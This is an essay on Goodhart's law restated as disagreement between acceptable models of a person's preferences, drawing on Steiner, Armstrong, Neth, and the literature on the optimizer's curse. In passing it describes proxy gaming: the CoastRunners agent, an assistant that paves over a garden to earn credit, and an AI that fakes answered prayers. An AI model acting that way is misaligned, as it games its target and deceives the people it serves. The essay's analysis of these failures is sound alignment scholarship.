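An observer infers a meta-preference the way it infers any other preference, from words and actions. In the short talk *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, Steiner considers a smoker who wants to quit. This could mean that he would take a pill that stopped him smoking, that he has certain feelings and ways of talking about the habit, or that, if he were helping to train a very capable AI, he would try to change its code so that it did not count smoking among his real preferences. Steiner says that these actions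 share a pattern but no essence. Like other preferences, meta-preferences can be narrow in scope and conflict with each other.

Endorsement excludes models that would be acceptable on prediction alone, such as the reversed account of the woman and her porridge. People also reject models of themselves in the finest possible detail, because these lead to conclusions such as "whatever she did is what she wanted", or that she wants to obey the laws of physics. Prediction in turn excludes flattering models that people might endorse. A miser may like to be described as generous, but the description will not predict what he does with his money.

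People can also have views about their meta-preferences. A man who spends his evenings on random videos may want an AI to ignore this when it works out what he values. He may also think that he is too hard on himself about such things, and have a view about that opinion, and so on. No finite mind contains the whole series. Steiner describes two ways to deal with this. One treats every level as the work of the same mind and looks for a set of judgements that is acceptable by its own standards. The other, which he prefers, treats the higher levels as corrections to the ordinary preferences and looks for a scheme in which the corrections converge quickly. It is an open question whether they converge for real people.

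### The circle

An AI needs a model of a smoker to interpret what he says and does and learn what he endorses. Suppose one AI starts by trusting what people say on reflection. It takes "I wish I could quit" as his considered view and removes smoking from his preferences. Another starts by trusting what people buy. It interprets the same sentence as politeness towards his doctor, and sees his next packet of cigarettes as confirming that interpretation. If each AI then uses its own model to judge whether he approves of that model, each may conclude that he does.

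*Goodhart: Endgame* admits this: "This is self-referential. I think that's acceptable." Steiner thinks people may want an AI to reason about them in a particular way without having a deep justification for it. There are good reasons for this view. People have only their own judgement to use when they revise their judgement, and most of them don't conclude that revising it is pointless. It is also hard to see what other standard could determine which models are acceptable. Principles that make no reference to humans can't, because a person's behaviour fits too many pairs of planner and reward.

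The more troubling objection is that the result depends on where the AI starts, as it did with the smoker. Steiner accepts this and says that some of the dependence is essential. For example, an AI has to begin with the idea that it should learn the values of humans, and not those of the evolutionary process that made them. He compares part of the remaining freedom to the choice of a prior, the probabilities a statistician assigns before seeing any data. This comparison is a little too comforting, because statisticians with different priors usually come to agree as evidence accumulates, while the two AIs may agree on everything the smoker does and still differ over what his behavior shows about his wishes.

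In his talk, Steiner describes an AI that changes its account of a person's preferences to suit their meta-preferences, which changes the meta-preferences in turn, and so on. He compares this to water running downhill. The water may stop at a nearby lake, where the result is still recognizably that person with somewhat more consistent wishes. Or it may run all the way to the ocean, where very different people would end up with the same values and nothing of the original person remains, which he would regard as a failure.

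The picture assumes that we can tell near from far, but people sometimes change abruptly. When a listener, Daniel Kokotajlo, suggested that a place one jump away might count as close, Steiner answered that distance was exactly the problem. So it seems that a designer has to pick a starting point, and "acceptable" then means acceptable from there. How much this matters depends on whether other sensible starting points lead to roughly the same place, and Steiner's posts give no way to check that for a real person.

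### Choice without meta-preferences

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) tries to do without endorsement, judging what is good for people whose choices conflict without asking what they truly want. It separates the options from "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation that may change the choice but that a planner should not treat as part of the options, such as the time of choosing, how the alternatives are presented, or which one is the default. Option x is better than y for a person if, under every condition the planner admits, they never choose y when x is available. If their choices conflict across those conditions, the rule does not rank the two.

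Suppose someone chooses strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but takes none when there are thirty. One could judge that taking none is best for him, since he chose that over all thirty, or that strawberry is best, since he chooses it when the decision does not overwhelm him. Bernheim and Rangel treat both judgements as potentially valid.

The rule can't rank options in a cycle. Suppose it ranked a above b, b above c, and c above a. If a person were offered all three, then whichever they chose, the rule would rank another available option above it, which implies they would never choose it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rule draws more distinctions than any other rule that never overrules a choice made under admissible conditions.

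The planner must now decide which conditions to admit. Admitting more can leave more pairs of options unranked but never fewer, so the planner is strongly tempted to exclude some. Bernheim and Rangel reject the idea of asking people which of their own choices should count. Suppose that at noon a woman chooses fruit for the evening, and in the evening she takes cake. She would have to decide which choice to respect at noon or earlier, when the cake is still hours away. She also chose the fruit hours ahead, so her decision would not be neutral between the two. More generally, a choice between choices is itself a choice, and giving it authority over the others is arbitrary. Defending it by a still higher choice starts a series with "no logical stopping point", and the levels may contradict each other.

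This is a strong argument against Steiner's use of meta-preferences, since he faces the same series. He would presumably answer that the arbitrariness is tolerable. To avoid it, the economists propose excluding choices in which people misunderstood their options. For example, American visitors to Britain get hurt because they look left before stepping into the road, while the traffic comes from the right, but nobody concludes that they want to be hit by a car. Evidence about attention, memory or eyesight can identify such cases.

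Bernheim and Rangel apply this to addiction, arguing that repeated use of a drug disrupts the brain's system for forecasting rewards whenever the person meets cues associated with the drug. Choices made near those cues rest on bad information, so a planner should rely on choices made elsewhere, such as a commitment made in advance. This gives the planner a factual reason to favour treatment for the heroin user, without having to ask which desire he is glad to have. But the argument works only if the craving is a mistaken forecast, and not if he correctly predicts how the next dose will feel and wants it anyway.

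### A believer and two accounts of her

A harder case for all these criteria is a woman who prays every day, keeps the fasts and gives a tenth of her income to her church. A secular psychologist models her as wanting company, relief from anxiety and a sense of order, which she has learned to get through prayer. A fellow believer models her as wanting to please God, with company and calm as welcome side effects. Both models predict that she will go to church on Sunday.

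Competence can rule out crude versions of either account. If she wanted only company, she would skip the prayers that nobody sees and might move to a livelier congregation with a different creed. If she wanted only to please God, her attendance would not drop when her friends moved away. But the psychologist can add that prayer comforts her only because she believes God hears it, so she will refuse anything openly offered as a substitute, and the fellow believer can add that faithful people get lonely and tired. The two models may then predict her behavior about equally well, like the rival interpretations of Ella.

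They still disagree about how to help her. Suppose an AI could give her the convincing but false impression that God was answering her prayers. By the psychologist's model, this could be one of the best things to happen to her, as long as she never found out. By the fellow believer's model, it is a fraud about what she cares about most. Even an AI that was sure there is no God could not dismiss the believer's model for that reason. As with the strawberry, the model has to describe the world in her terms, and "she wants to please God" helps predict what she does whether or not God exists.

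Bernheim and Rangel's rule settles little for a religious believer. If she once stayed in bed on a Sunday when she could have gone to church, the rule no longer ranks church above bed, unless the planner can exclude that choice. An atheist might say that she misunderstands her options every time she prays, because she thinks somebody is listening, and exclude nearly all her religious choices. A fellow believer might exclude the Sunday in bed, because she lost sight of what was at stake. Visitors to Britain who look the wrong way before crossing the road would agree afterwards that a car was coming, but nobody can say when the believer has misunderstood her options without taking a view on whether God exists. Bernheim and Rangel recommend marking disputed choices as provisionally suspect and checking how the verdicts change with and without them, but in her case nearly every verdict would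 change.

It is more useful to ask how she wants to be modelled. She would reject an account in which God is only a source of comfort, but she might well accept one in which she wants to please God and also likes the company. So a psychologist's model could be acceptable if it treats her faith as something she cares about for its own sake. This fits the view in *Goodhart: Endgame* that several accounts of what one person values can all be acceptable.

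Her endorsement may come with conditions, though. *Conditional meta-preferences* describes some people who want to adopt a philosophical position if they hear a very convincing argument for it, and others who want to keep a belief even against strong evidence but would want to drop it if most of their social group did. A good enough argument could change which model she accepts if she is like the first group. If she is like the second, the psychologist seems to have been largely right, and she is unlikely to describe herself that way. An AI has to interpret what she says and does to find out which group she is like, and its interpretation will depend on which of the two models it uses.

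She may also change her mind. Suppose she loses her faith at fifty and says that all she ever wanted was company. At thirty she would have called that false. This is the same problem as the fruit and the cake, but over twenty years instead of an afternoon. Her later view draws on more experience, but she held her earlier view while she was living the life in question. An AI that had to plan for her whole life could not use competence or endorsement to decide which view to believe.

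## Goodhart's law as disagreement between acceptable models

Once we know which models of a person are acceptable, we can state Goodhart's law without mentioning a true utility function. Steiner's rule is to take the usual statement and replace "proxy" with "one model" and "true values" with "other models", especially those that people find obvious when they reason in words. The law then becomes the claim that strong optimization by one model of a person tends to produce outcomes that are bad by other acceptable models of the same person. For example, the psychologist's model may favour faking answers to the praying woman's prayers, while the fellow believer's model does not.

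Taken literally, the first replacement excludes some obvious cases of Goodhart's law. For example, the CoastRunners agent optimized the game's score, which nobody would accept as a model of what the researchers wanted. To include such cases, it seems best to allow the optimized target to be any proxy and require only that the models used to judge the outcome be acceptable.

### The domain of agreement

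Two descriptions of the same thing can agree for years and then disagree. Steiner remarks that even a thermostat has several models. In one, it wants the room to be at 20 degrees, and in another, it wants its own sensor to be at 20 degrees. In an ordinary house, the room and the sensor are at the same temperature. But if you hold a candle under the sensor, the heating stays off in a cold room. The thermostat then has what it wants according to the sensor model but not the room model, although nothing inside it is in conflict.

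A reader suggested to Steiner that the word "model" was unnecessary, since people have many preferences that conflict in unfamiliar situations. For example, someone who dislikes killing people and likes saving lives may face a runaway trolley that will kill several people unless they divert it towards one. Steiner accepted this rephrasing, but he doesn't think of the preferences as small agents that bargain inside the person. Nobody facing the trolley negotiates a deal to push the lever one way for part of the time and the other way for the rest.

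Steiner offers two ways to think about where a preference stops being reliable. A model may come with a stated limit, such as a physics textbook's warning that Newton's mechanics fails near the speed of light. Or we can compare many models, trusting them where they broadly agree and less as they diverge. He calls the region of agreement a domain of validity, which we call a "domain of agreement" here.

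He does not give a formula, but his second idea is easy to make exact. Suppose each acceptable model m gives a state s a score m(s). For a tolerance ε, the domain of agreement is the set of states where |m(s) − n(s)| ≤ ε for every pair of acceptable models m and n. Because the scores concern what the person wants, a state is outside the domain if two models assign the person opposite preferences there, even if they always predict the same behaviour.

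Suppose a retired man does 20 hours of cooking, cleaning and gardening a week, and an AI assistant can take over x of those hours. He has sometimes paid someone to do an hour of this work and was glad he did. In model 1, the chores are a burden and each hour the assistant takes over is worth 1, so the change is worth x. In model 2, he also likes to be useful, so each further hour is worth less than the one before, and the change is worth x − 0.1x².

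| Hours taken over (x) | Model 1 | Model 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | −20 | 40 |

The two models differ by 0.1x². With a tolerance of 0.1, the domain of agreement ends at one hour, which is about as far as his past behaviour goes. An assistant that maximizes model 1 takes over all 20 hours, which is worth 20 under model 1 and −20 under model 2. This is Goodhart's law in the model-relative framing. The failure does not have to occur in both directions. An assistant that maximizes model 2 takes over five hours, which is an improvement under both models.

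The example also shows two difficulties with the definition. Each extra hour up to five is an improvement under both models, even though the gap between them grows. A small tolerance would therefore exclude changes that are improvements under both models. We could define agreement by direction instead, but then we would lose the warning that the gap is growing.

The other difficulty is that utility has no natural unit. The function 2x − 0.2x² ranks every number of hours as model 2 does, so it describes the same preferences. But it gives five hours a score of 5, the same as model 1, and one hour a score of 1.8, where models 1 and 2 had almost agreed. The domain of agreement is therefore meaningful only once the models are on a common scale. In the table, both models score the present situation as 0 and value the first small step equally. This works because both describe the man's life in terms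 of hours of chores. Steiner regards comparing preferences across models that describe the world differently as an open problem.

### The four mechanisms restated

Steiner translates Garrabrant's four mechanisms into the new terms. The versions below apply his replacement rule directly and do not use his wording.

In regressional Goodhart, the difference between two models takes the place of noise. Suppose an AI searches thousands of listings to find a woman a flat, using one model of her preferences inferred from the listings she lingers over and another inferred from what she tells her friends. Each model's score for a flat is the sum of a part the models share and a part specific to that model. If all three parts are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero, a flat that scores 10 by either model has an expected score of 5 by the other.

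In Garrabrant's version, the missing five points are error, but here they may reflect something she really wants by one account of her, such as high ceilings that she never mentions. Steiner also puts a pressure towards variance under this heading. An option whose scores vary widely between models is more likely to come top by one of them, so searching harder with any single model tends to find options on which the models disagree. The loss is usually mild, and she may be happy with the flat by both models.

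The retired man's case is an example of extremal Goodhart. Both models fit what he has done so far because 0.1x² is too small to notice at one hour. In Garrabrant's circle example, the true goal has a definite value at the extreme point, but here model 2's score of −20 is an extrapolation from the behavior of a man who has only ever given up an hour or so. A third model, x − 0.02x², fits that behavior about as well and gives 20 hours a score of 12. Twenty hours is worrying because models that were nearly indistinguishable at one hour now give scores ranging from −20 to 20.

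In causal Goodhart, someone raises the score under one model by changing something that matters in that model but is only an effect of what matters in another. Suppose that under one model a man wants to spend his evenings with friends, and under a more detailed model he wants the laughter, warmth and familiar voices. Seeing his friends causes these sensations, so the models agree about every ordinary evening. A machine that imitated his friends' voices perfectly could give him the sensations without the friends. Steiner notes that when one model is a finer-grained version of another, some ways of acting on the finer one can leave the coarser one unchanged.

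In adversarial Goodhart, another agent exploits disagreement between acceptable models. If a shopping assistant infers what people want from how long they look at things, sellers have a reason to design pages that are hard to leave. Their products then score well under the browsing model but badly under a model inferred from what people keep and return. A seller can do this without hiding anything about the product, as long as it knows which model the assistant uses. A more ambitious seller might instead change a customer's tastes, so that every model fitted to her later behaviour favours the product. Detecting this would require keeping a model fitted to her behaviour before the change.

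### When a concept splits

Models of a person often disagree because they rely on a concept whose parts no longer go together. Armstrong calls this model splintering in his slides *“Generalised” models*. Suppose Homer had programmed an AI to increase people's honour. In his world, reputation, courage, revenge and a right to precedence could seem like parts of a single thing. People have since used the word for chastity, personal integrity, creditworthiness and much else, and a person often has some of these without the others. An AI that still maximized "honour" would have to choose between a man's good name and his honesty whenever a lie would protect his name, and Homer's instruction would not help it choose.

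Armstrong discusses the moral ideas "Honour is vital", "Women should be protected" and "Happiness is important". He thinks that honour has already splintered, gender roles are splintering now, and happiness probably will later. People now associate happiness with having friends, good health and a continuous sense of who one is. An AI might one day create beings that feel pleasure but have no memory from one moment to the next. Armstrong thinks there is no answer yet to whether such beings would be happy, and that people will have to choose one. Some answers would still be clearly wrong, such as counting statues of happy people as happy.

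The formal version starts with a reward defined on a few features of the world, then moves to a description with more features. A refactoring is a reward on the new description that matches the old reward in every situation the old description covered. Suppose a factory robot earns a point for each red object, and in the factory every red object is a smooth cube and every blue one is a furry egg. Counting smooth objects or cubes would give the same total as counting red objects, as would any weighted mix of the three whose weights sum to one. If a furry red cube then arrives, it is worth 1 if the robot counts red objects and 0 if it counts smooth ones, so the reward has splintered.

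A richer description does not always cause splintering. If someone notices that a few of the cubes are reddish purple, the three ways of counting still agree as long as no object mixes the properties of the two kinds. Splintering can also happen without anyone adding a feature, when the world changes so that the old features stop occurring together.

Armstrong's definition counts only "natural" refactorings, which are roughly the simple ones. Without this restriction, every reward would splinter, because one could always refactor it to count all red objects except one particular cube. Simplicity was not enough to decide between accounts of the woman and her porridge, but the task is easier here. The restriction only has to exclude arbitrary exceptions, and the robot's designers have already fixed what the robot should do in familiar cases.

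The set of natural refactorings plays the same role as Steiner's set of acceptable models, and the situations in which they agree form a domain of agreement. Steiner attributes to Armstrong the idea that Goodhart's law is model splintering for values.

Armstrong also distinguishes preferences that a person has not yet expressed in enough detail from preferences that are undefined. In an example of the first kind, the factory manager may keep one red cube in a glass case to show visitors. He clearly wants the robot to leave it alone, although he never thought to say so, and asking him would settle the matter.

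Armstrong's example of undefined preferences is a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. His commitments were all strong, and at the time he could hold them together. By 1991, communist rule had ended and Croatia had declared independence from Yugoslavia. If asked in 1985 which commitment he would keep, he might have had no answer or made one up on the spot. More questions would not have revealed a preference he did not have, so an AI acting for him would need a way to resolve the ambiguity as well as a way to collect his answers.

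These cases can be hard to tell apart because people will usually answer a question when asked. Steiner's idea of a competent preference suggests a test. If the retired man says the assistant should leave him the garden no matter how the question is phrased, he had a preference all along and model 1 is no longer acceptable. If he wants to give up the garden when the question is about rest but keep it when the question is about being useful, both models remain acceptable.

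### Whether the theorems need a true utility function

Most mathematical work on Goodhart's law assumes a true utility function, but the results often hold without one, because they compare two scores for the same options and the mathematics is the same whatever the scores represent. Maier and colleagues note, for example, that their reasoning about tails also applies to the gap between two versions of a developer's objective, neither of which has to be the true goal.

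Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by a set of features that all matter to a person. An AI's proxy includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another, and each feature has a lowest possible value. They conclude that under certain conditions, optimizing any fixed incomplete proxy eventually leaves the person arbitrarily worse off.

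In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Sven Neth (2026) reproduces the proof of a basic theorem: if optimization converges to a state where the proxy is as high as possible, every feature missing from the proxy is at its lowest value there. If a missing feature were above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some resources without affecting the proxy. Using those resources to increase a feature in the proxy would raise the proxy, so it could not already have been at its maximum.

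Neth gives an example with two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), neither of which can go below zero. Limited resources require 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. True utility is x + y, which is highest when both are about 3.32. The proxy is x alone, perhaps because nobody can measure beauty. Suppose the world starts with 3 of each and an optimizer raises happiness, reducing beauty only when the resource limit requires it.

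| Happiness (x) | Beauty (y) | True utility (x + y) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

True utility rises at first, while there are spare resources. Then each gain in happiness requires giving up more beauty than the last, until the final gain of about 0.08 uses up a whole unit of beauty.

### How much the conditions assume

The basic theorem identifies where optimization ends but doesn't show that the end is bad. To show that, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a condition called Compactness. It requires that, for any level of true utility, the set of states that resources allow and that reach at least that level is closed and bounded, ignoring the lower limits on features. So nobody can keep reducing one feature forever, put the freed resources into others, and hold true utility above a fixed level. They prove that Compactness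 holds exactly when, for any proxy and any level of utility, optimization eventually keeps true utility at or below that level, provided some feature missing from the proxy can fall low enough.

Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because features often cannot fall far enough. If the world starts with 2 units each of happiness and beauty, the same optimizer raises true utility only slightly, from 4 to 4.25, because beauty cannot fall below zero. A NeurIPS review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) makes a related point when it summarizes the theorem, roughly, as the claim that an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if an arbitrarily bad region exists.

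Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function that is bounded below. Suppose we replace x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The new function ranks all states as before, and maximizing happiness still leads to the corner with no beauty. But Compactness now fails, only because the numbers assigned to the states have changed.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if, in every best feasible state, at least one feature missing from the proxy is above its lowest value. Maximizing the proxy then never reaches a best state. Actual Balance holds if some missing feature is above its lowest value now, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its lowest is worse than the present. Maximizing the proxy then ends up worse than doing nothing. For example, a university department that counts publications may gain from publishing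 more papers of slightly less significance, but if Actual Balance holds, no number of worthless papers would be as good as what the department produces now.

| Condition | What has to be fixed about true utility |
|---|---|
| Compactness | The ranking of states and the relative sizes of the differences between them |
| Actual Balance | The ranking of states, which may be incomplete |
| Minimal Balance | Only which states are best |

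Neth takes this as good news for people who doubt that value comes in unique numbers. But the retired man's two models also rank the options differently. So we have to ask whether a condition holds for models with different rankings, as well as whether it still holds after a change of scale.

We can check this in the example of happiness and beauty. Suppose the acceptable models value the world at wx + y, where w is how much a unit of happiness counts relative to a unit of beauty, and the world again starts with 3 of each. If w is below about 2.4, the corner with no beauty is worse than the start. If w is between 2.4 and 19, the corner is better than the start, but some other state is better still. If w is above 19, the corner is the best state available, so maximizing happiness alone is right.

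The theorem about harm requires the acceptable models to agree about something, but it does not require a unique true utility function. If they all have w below 2.4, maximizing happiness makes things worse according to every one of them, even though they disagree about the best balance. Neth remarks that the ranking in Actual Balance need not be complete, so we can use one that puts a state above another only when every acceptable model does, and leaves the other pairs unranked. Neth does not apply his condition to a set of models, but his proof would still work if he did.

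How far the acceptable models agree in this way depends on the person and the starting point. Neth finds Actual Balance plausible because the present is usually somewhat well-rounded, and there is often some reason for the way things are. This argument is less convincing for someone whose life is going badly. If the world starts with 1 unit each of happiness and beauty, moving to the corner more than doubles the total.

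The theorem also covers only proxies that leave features out, and only the long run. Neth points out that a proxy might include every feature but combine them too simply, for example by adding them up without weights. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that include everything but are wrong about a few states. Its simplest model has finitely many states and one human value function, which scores each state from 0, the worst imaginable, to 1, the best. Training guarantees only that the AI's value function differs from the human one on at most some fraction of states. A value function is catastrophic if the expected human value falls to its lowest possible level as optimization becomes arbitrarily strong.

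If people consider no state perfect and do not value all states equally, a catastrophic function can provably pass the test as soon as the test allows a single error. The function only has to give the worst state a score of 1. If people consider some states perfect, the function must be wrong about all of those states and one more, so people who would be fully content with many outcomes are safer.

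In their example, an AI controls two railway switches and two approaching trains. The value to the human is 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. The AI's scores are the same, except that the crash scores 1. One optimizer that Cross and colleagues describe starts with a probability for each state, multiplies it by e^(kg), where g is the AI's score for that state and k is the strength of optimization, and rescales the results to sum to one. If the four states start out equally likely, the expected human value before optimization is 0.5. When k is 10, the probability of a crash is about 70 percent and the expected human value is about 0.26. When k is 50, a crash is almost certain.

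These theorems show that a catastrophic function can pass the test, but not how likely training is to produce one. They still apply if any acceptable model replaces the single human value function. A large domain of agreement between acceptable models therefore gives little protection by itself. For example, 20 switches have about a million settings. Two models could agree on all but one of them, and a strong optimizer using one model could still choose that setting.

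### Where the two framings differ

The two framings give the same verdict whenever the acceptable models agree about the outcome. The burning boat and the train crash are bad by every acceptable model of the people involved, so they are also bad if we judge them by those people's true utility function. If a person had only one acceptable model, the model-relative framing would be the same as the true-utility framing. Steiner notes that conflicts between models never come up in tic-tac-toe, because people can picture all the possibilities. When judging a whole galaxy, people can only apply preferences to the parts and properties they understand, and those preferences can conflict.

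In the true-utility framing, giving up all 20 hours is either good or bad for the retired man, and better evidence should eventually show which. In the model-relative framing, there may be nothing more to find out. We would still know that the outcome is excellent by one acceptable model and terrible by another, and this might be reason enough not to impose it on him.

They also differ about the argument that value learning is doomed, which compares a learned model with a function that nobody has. Steiner writes that when we compare models with other models, "nothing there is unknowable". He has a point, since we can calculate the gap of 0.1x² from the two models alone. But we can compare only the models we have, and a third acceptable model might diverge much sooner. We also have to decide which models are acceptable, and for the smoker who wants to quit, this depended on where the AI started.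 So the comparison is possible in principle, which is progress, but it could still be very hard for an actual person.

The difference also affects what is worth finding out. Neth asks when it is better to find and maximize true utility than to rely on a proxy. It is better when the effort required, measured in utility, is less than what the proxy loses compared with the best state. In the example of happiness and beauty, that loss is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4 units. If there is no true utility function, no amount of effort will find it. It might still be worth learning where the acceptable models start to diverge, but that knowledge may have a different value under each model, and comparing those values requires the common scale that the retired man's models needed.

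### Mistakes that leave the models in agreement

The restated law gives no warning when all the acceptable models make the same mistake. Suppose every model of the retired man includes his chores, rest and money but omits his daughter, who comes on Saturdays to help in the garden. Relieving him of three hours of gardening looks good under all of them, but then his daughter has less reason to visit, and he is miserable.

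His misery is new evidence, and afterwards no model that leaves out his daughter is acceptable. Under the model-relative framing, we can therefore say that the earlier models were wrong only after he has reacted. The true-utility framing lets us say that they were wrong all along, although it gives us no way to find out sooner. Someone who prefers the model-relative framing could say that the earlier models would not have survived better evidence. But that judges them against models that nobody has yet, which loses some of the advantage of comparing only available models.

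Combining the models does not help if they all omit the same important feature. Neth raises this objection to the proposal to use a set of proxies and do well on all of them. Suppose one model includes happiness, another includes happiness and beauty, and neither includes privacy. Their average is also an incomplete proxy. If privacy uses resources that could go towards happiness or beauty, the basic theorem implies that maximizing the average drives privacy to its lowest possible value. The two models may agree closely while this happens.

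The other kind of failure has little to do with what anyone wants. It happens when people are wrong about what a system will do, and Steiner says it is the most common type, especially with present-day AI. Suppose the designers of the retired man's assistant give it credit for every hour of gardening he no longer has to do. They expect it to weed the flower beds, but it has the garden paved over. This is a bad outcome by every acceptable model of the man and of the designers, so comparing the models beforehand would not have revealed the problem. The mistake was in predicting what the credit would lead the assistant to do.

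## How to choose when the models disagree

An AI that acts for someone may have to choose when acceptable models of that person disagree. It then needs an aggregation rule, which turns the models' predictions into one choice. In Steiner's example, we make ten models of a man's tastes and use each to predict how he would rate a strange new meal out of ten. Nine models give it 2 and the tenth gives it 1,000. Steiner remarks that anyone looking for the best meal would be tempted to try this one. We can add to the example a familiar meal that all ten models rate 7.

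| Rule | Strange meal | Familiar meal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 101.8 | 7 | Strange |
| Median | 2 | 7 | Familiar |
| Worst case | 2 | 7 | Familiar |
| Average minus half a standard deviation | −47.9 | 7 | Familiar |
| Average after rescaling each model's two ratings to 0 and 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Familiar |

The average favours the strange meal because one enormous number outweighs nine small ones. It would do so for any tenth rating above 52.

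The standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings spread, is 299.4 for the strange meal. If a planner subtracts λ standard deviations from the average, the familiar meal wins once λ exceeds about 0.32. The exact size of the tenth rating hardly matters, because each extra 10 points from the tenth model add 1 to the average and 3 to the standard deviation. Once λ is above a third, a higher rating from that model makes the strange meal less attractive.

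Steiner mentions penalizing variance as one way to keep a planner inside the domain of agreement, but the penalty can reject an option that every model prefers. Suppose nine models rate a third meal 8 and the tenth rates it 100. All ten rate it above the familiar meal's 7, but with λ at one half it scores 17.2 − 13.8 = 3.4 and loses. Choosing by the worst case picks the third meal over the familiar one, because its lowest rating is 8.

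The median has a different fault. Suppose a mushroom dish scores 8 under nine models and −1,000 under the tenth, which includes an allergy the man had as a child. The median is still 8, so the planner serves the mushrooms. Using the median protects the man from the strange meal only because it disregards any minority of models, even one that is right.

The last row of the table involves no pessimism. The familiar meal scores 1 under the nine models where it is the better of the two and 0 under the tenth, so it averages 0.9. The strange meal won the original average only because we treated the tenth model's points as worth the same as the other models' points.

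### Whether pessimism requires that no model is true

According to Steiner, the right rule depends on the kind of disagreement. If exactly one of the ten models is true and we don't know which, we should give each model a probability, revise those probabilities as evidence arrives, and choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average, as Bayesians do. Pessimism would be a mistake. If 1,000 men faced this choice, and each of the ten models were true of 100 of them, the strange meal would give them 101,800 points in total and the familiar meal 7,000.

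Steiner denies that any of the models is the true one. In that case there are no 100 men for whom the meal is really worth 1,000. For each man, the meal is wonderful by one reasonable description and poor by nine others. No further fact makes one of these descriptions the correct one, so the planner can't bet on which it is. Steiner concludes that it makes sense to give low ratings more weight than high ones.

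If no model is true, the planner loses its reason to average, but that doesn't give it a reason to be pessimistic. Utilitarians add up the welfare of many people without thinking that one of them is the real person, and someone could add up the verdicts of many models in the same way. Steiner's reason for pessimism is a meta-preference. He does not want an AI to act on one way of modelling him that predicts bliss when other reasonable ways give no clear answer. Many people would probably agree, at least when the stakes are high, but an enthusiastic gambler might not. So on this view, an AI should be cautious with people who want it to be.

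The other half of his claim, that a true model would make caution a mistake, is harder to defend.

### Reasons for a Bayesian to be cautious

A Bayesian can dislike risk. Suppose the ratings measure enjoyment, and each further point of enjoyment matters less to the man than the one before. If its value to him grows as the natural logarithm of the rating, the familiar meal is worth 1.95 and the strange one is worth 1.31 on average, so he should take the familiar meal even if one of the ten models is true. If he dislikes risk less, so that value grows as the square root of the rating, the strange meal is still better, with an average value of 4.43 against 2.65 for the familiar one.

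Steiner could reply that the ratings are meant to be utilities, which in decision theory already reflect a person's attitude to risk. If the strange meal has a utility of 1,000, the man would give up a certain 7 for any gamble with more than about a 0.5 percent chance of that meal and a 2 otherwise. Taking the logarithm would then count his dislike of risk twice.

Risk aversion is different from the caution Steiner has in mind. Suppose a restaurant rolls a ten-sided die for each customer. On a 1, it serves a dish that all ten models rate 1,000, and on any other number, a dish they all rate 2. The odds are the same as before, but the models now agree that a visit is worth 101.8 on average. A planner that guards only against disagreement between models would send the man in. The risk-averse man would stay away, for the same reason he refused the strange meal.

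Another reason for caution is that when someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, they have probably overrated it. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006. In their example, three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chooser should expect to be disappointed by that much. Ben-Haim (2020) derives the effect from the same example in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* reports that with 30 options, the winner is overrated by about two standard deviations. This is regressional Goodhart again, with the estimate as U.

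The expected disappointment falls as the options' true values move apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, which replaced some faulty simulation results. Calculating it for two options gives 0.56 if they are equally good, 0.21 if one is better by 2 units, and only 0.06 if one is better by 3 units, because errors then rarely affect which option is chosen.

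*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) includes a short proof of the curse and notes that the bias vanishes for a Bayesian who knows how true values are distributed. Suppose the true values of meals follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, and an estimate e has an error with standard deviation r. The corrected estimate is m + (e − m) × s²/(s² + r²). The noisier the estimate, the further this moves it towards the mean.

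Suppose meals average 5 with a standard deviation of 2. A dish the man often eats has an estimate of 7 with an error of 1, and a dish unlike anything he has eaten has an estimate of 9 with an error of 4. Correcting for error shrinks the estimates towards the average, to 6.6 and 5.8, so the familiar dish ranks higher. With equal errors, both estimates would have shrunk by the same proportion and the unfamiliar dish would have stayed ahead. When errors grow with distance from the data, the correction therefore favours familiar options without any special rule in their favour.

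The same thinking applies to the ten models in Steiner's example. The example gives them equal weight, but a Bayesian who has never known a meal to be worth more than 10 would give the tenth model very little. If that weight is below about 0.5 percent, the familiar meal has the higher average value. So a sensible prior could have much of the same effect as pessimism in this example.

The difficulty is getting a sensible prior. Smith and Winkler use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the spread of true values along with the values themselves. This works well when there are many comparable options, such as a company's past projects. But *AISC team report*, a 2023 report on optimizing less hard, argues that the best actions usually lie far from the region where designers have much data. The system then depends on prior beliefs about how reliable its proxy is for those actions, and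 such beliefs are notoriously hard to specify, so the correction is least trustworthy for the options that most need it.

### When the true model may not be on the list

Abram Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, adds that Bayesian learning does not guarantee calibration. Estimates are calibrated if nobody could improve them by systematically lowering the high ones or raising the low ones. Calibration reduces regressional Goodhart because a calibrated learner corrects high estimates that repeatedly turn out to be too high. But Bayesian guarantees of calibration usually require realizability, meaning that one of the hypotheses under consideration is true. Without it, beliefs may never settle, and even a calibrated learner has little protection against extreme values it has rarely seen.

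Steiner's two cases therefore leave out a third, in which a man has true values that none of the ten models describes. Someone who believes this has good reason to distrust the average without having to deny that true values exist.

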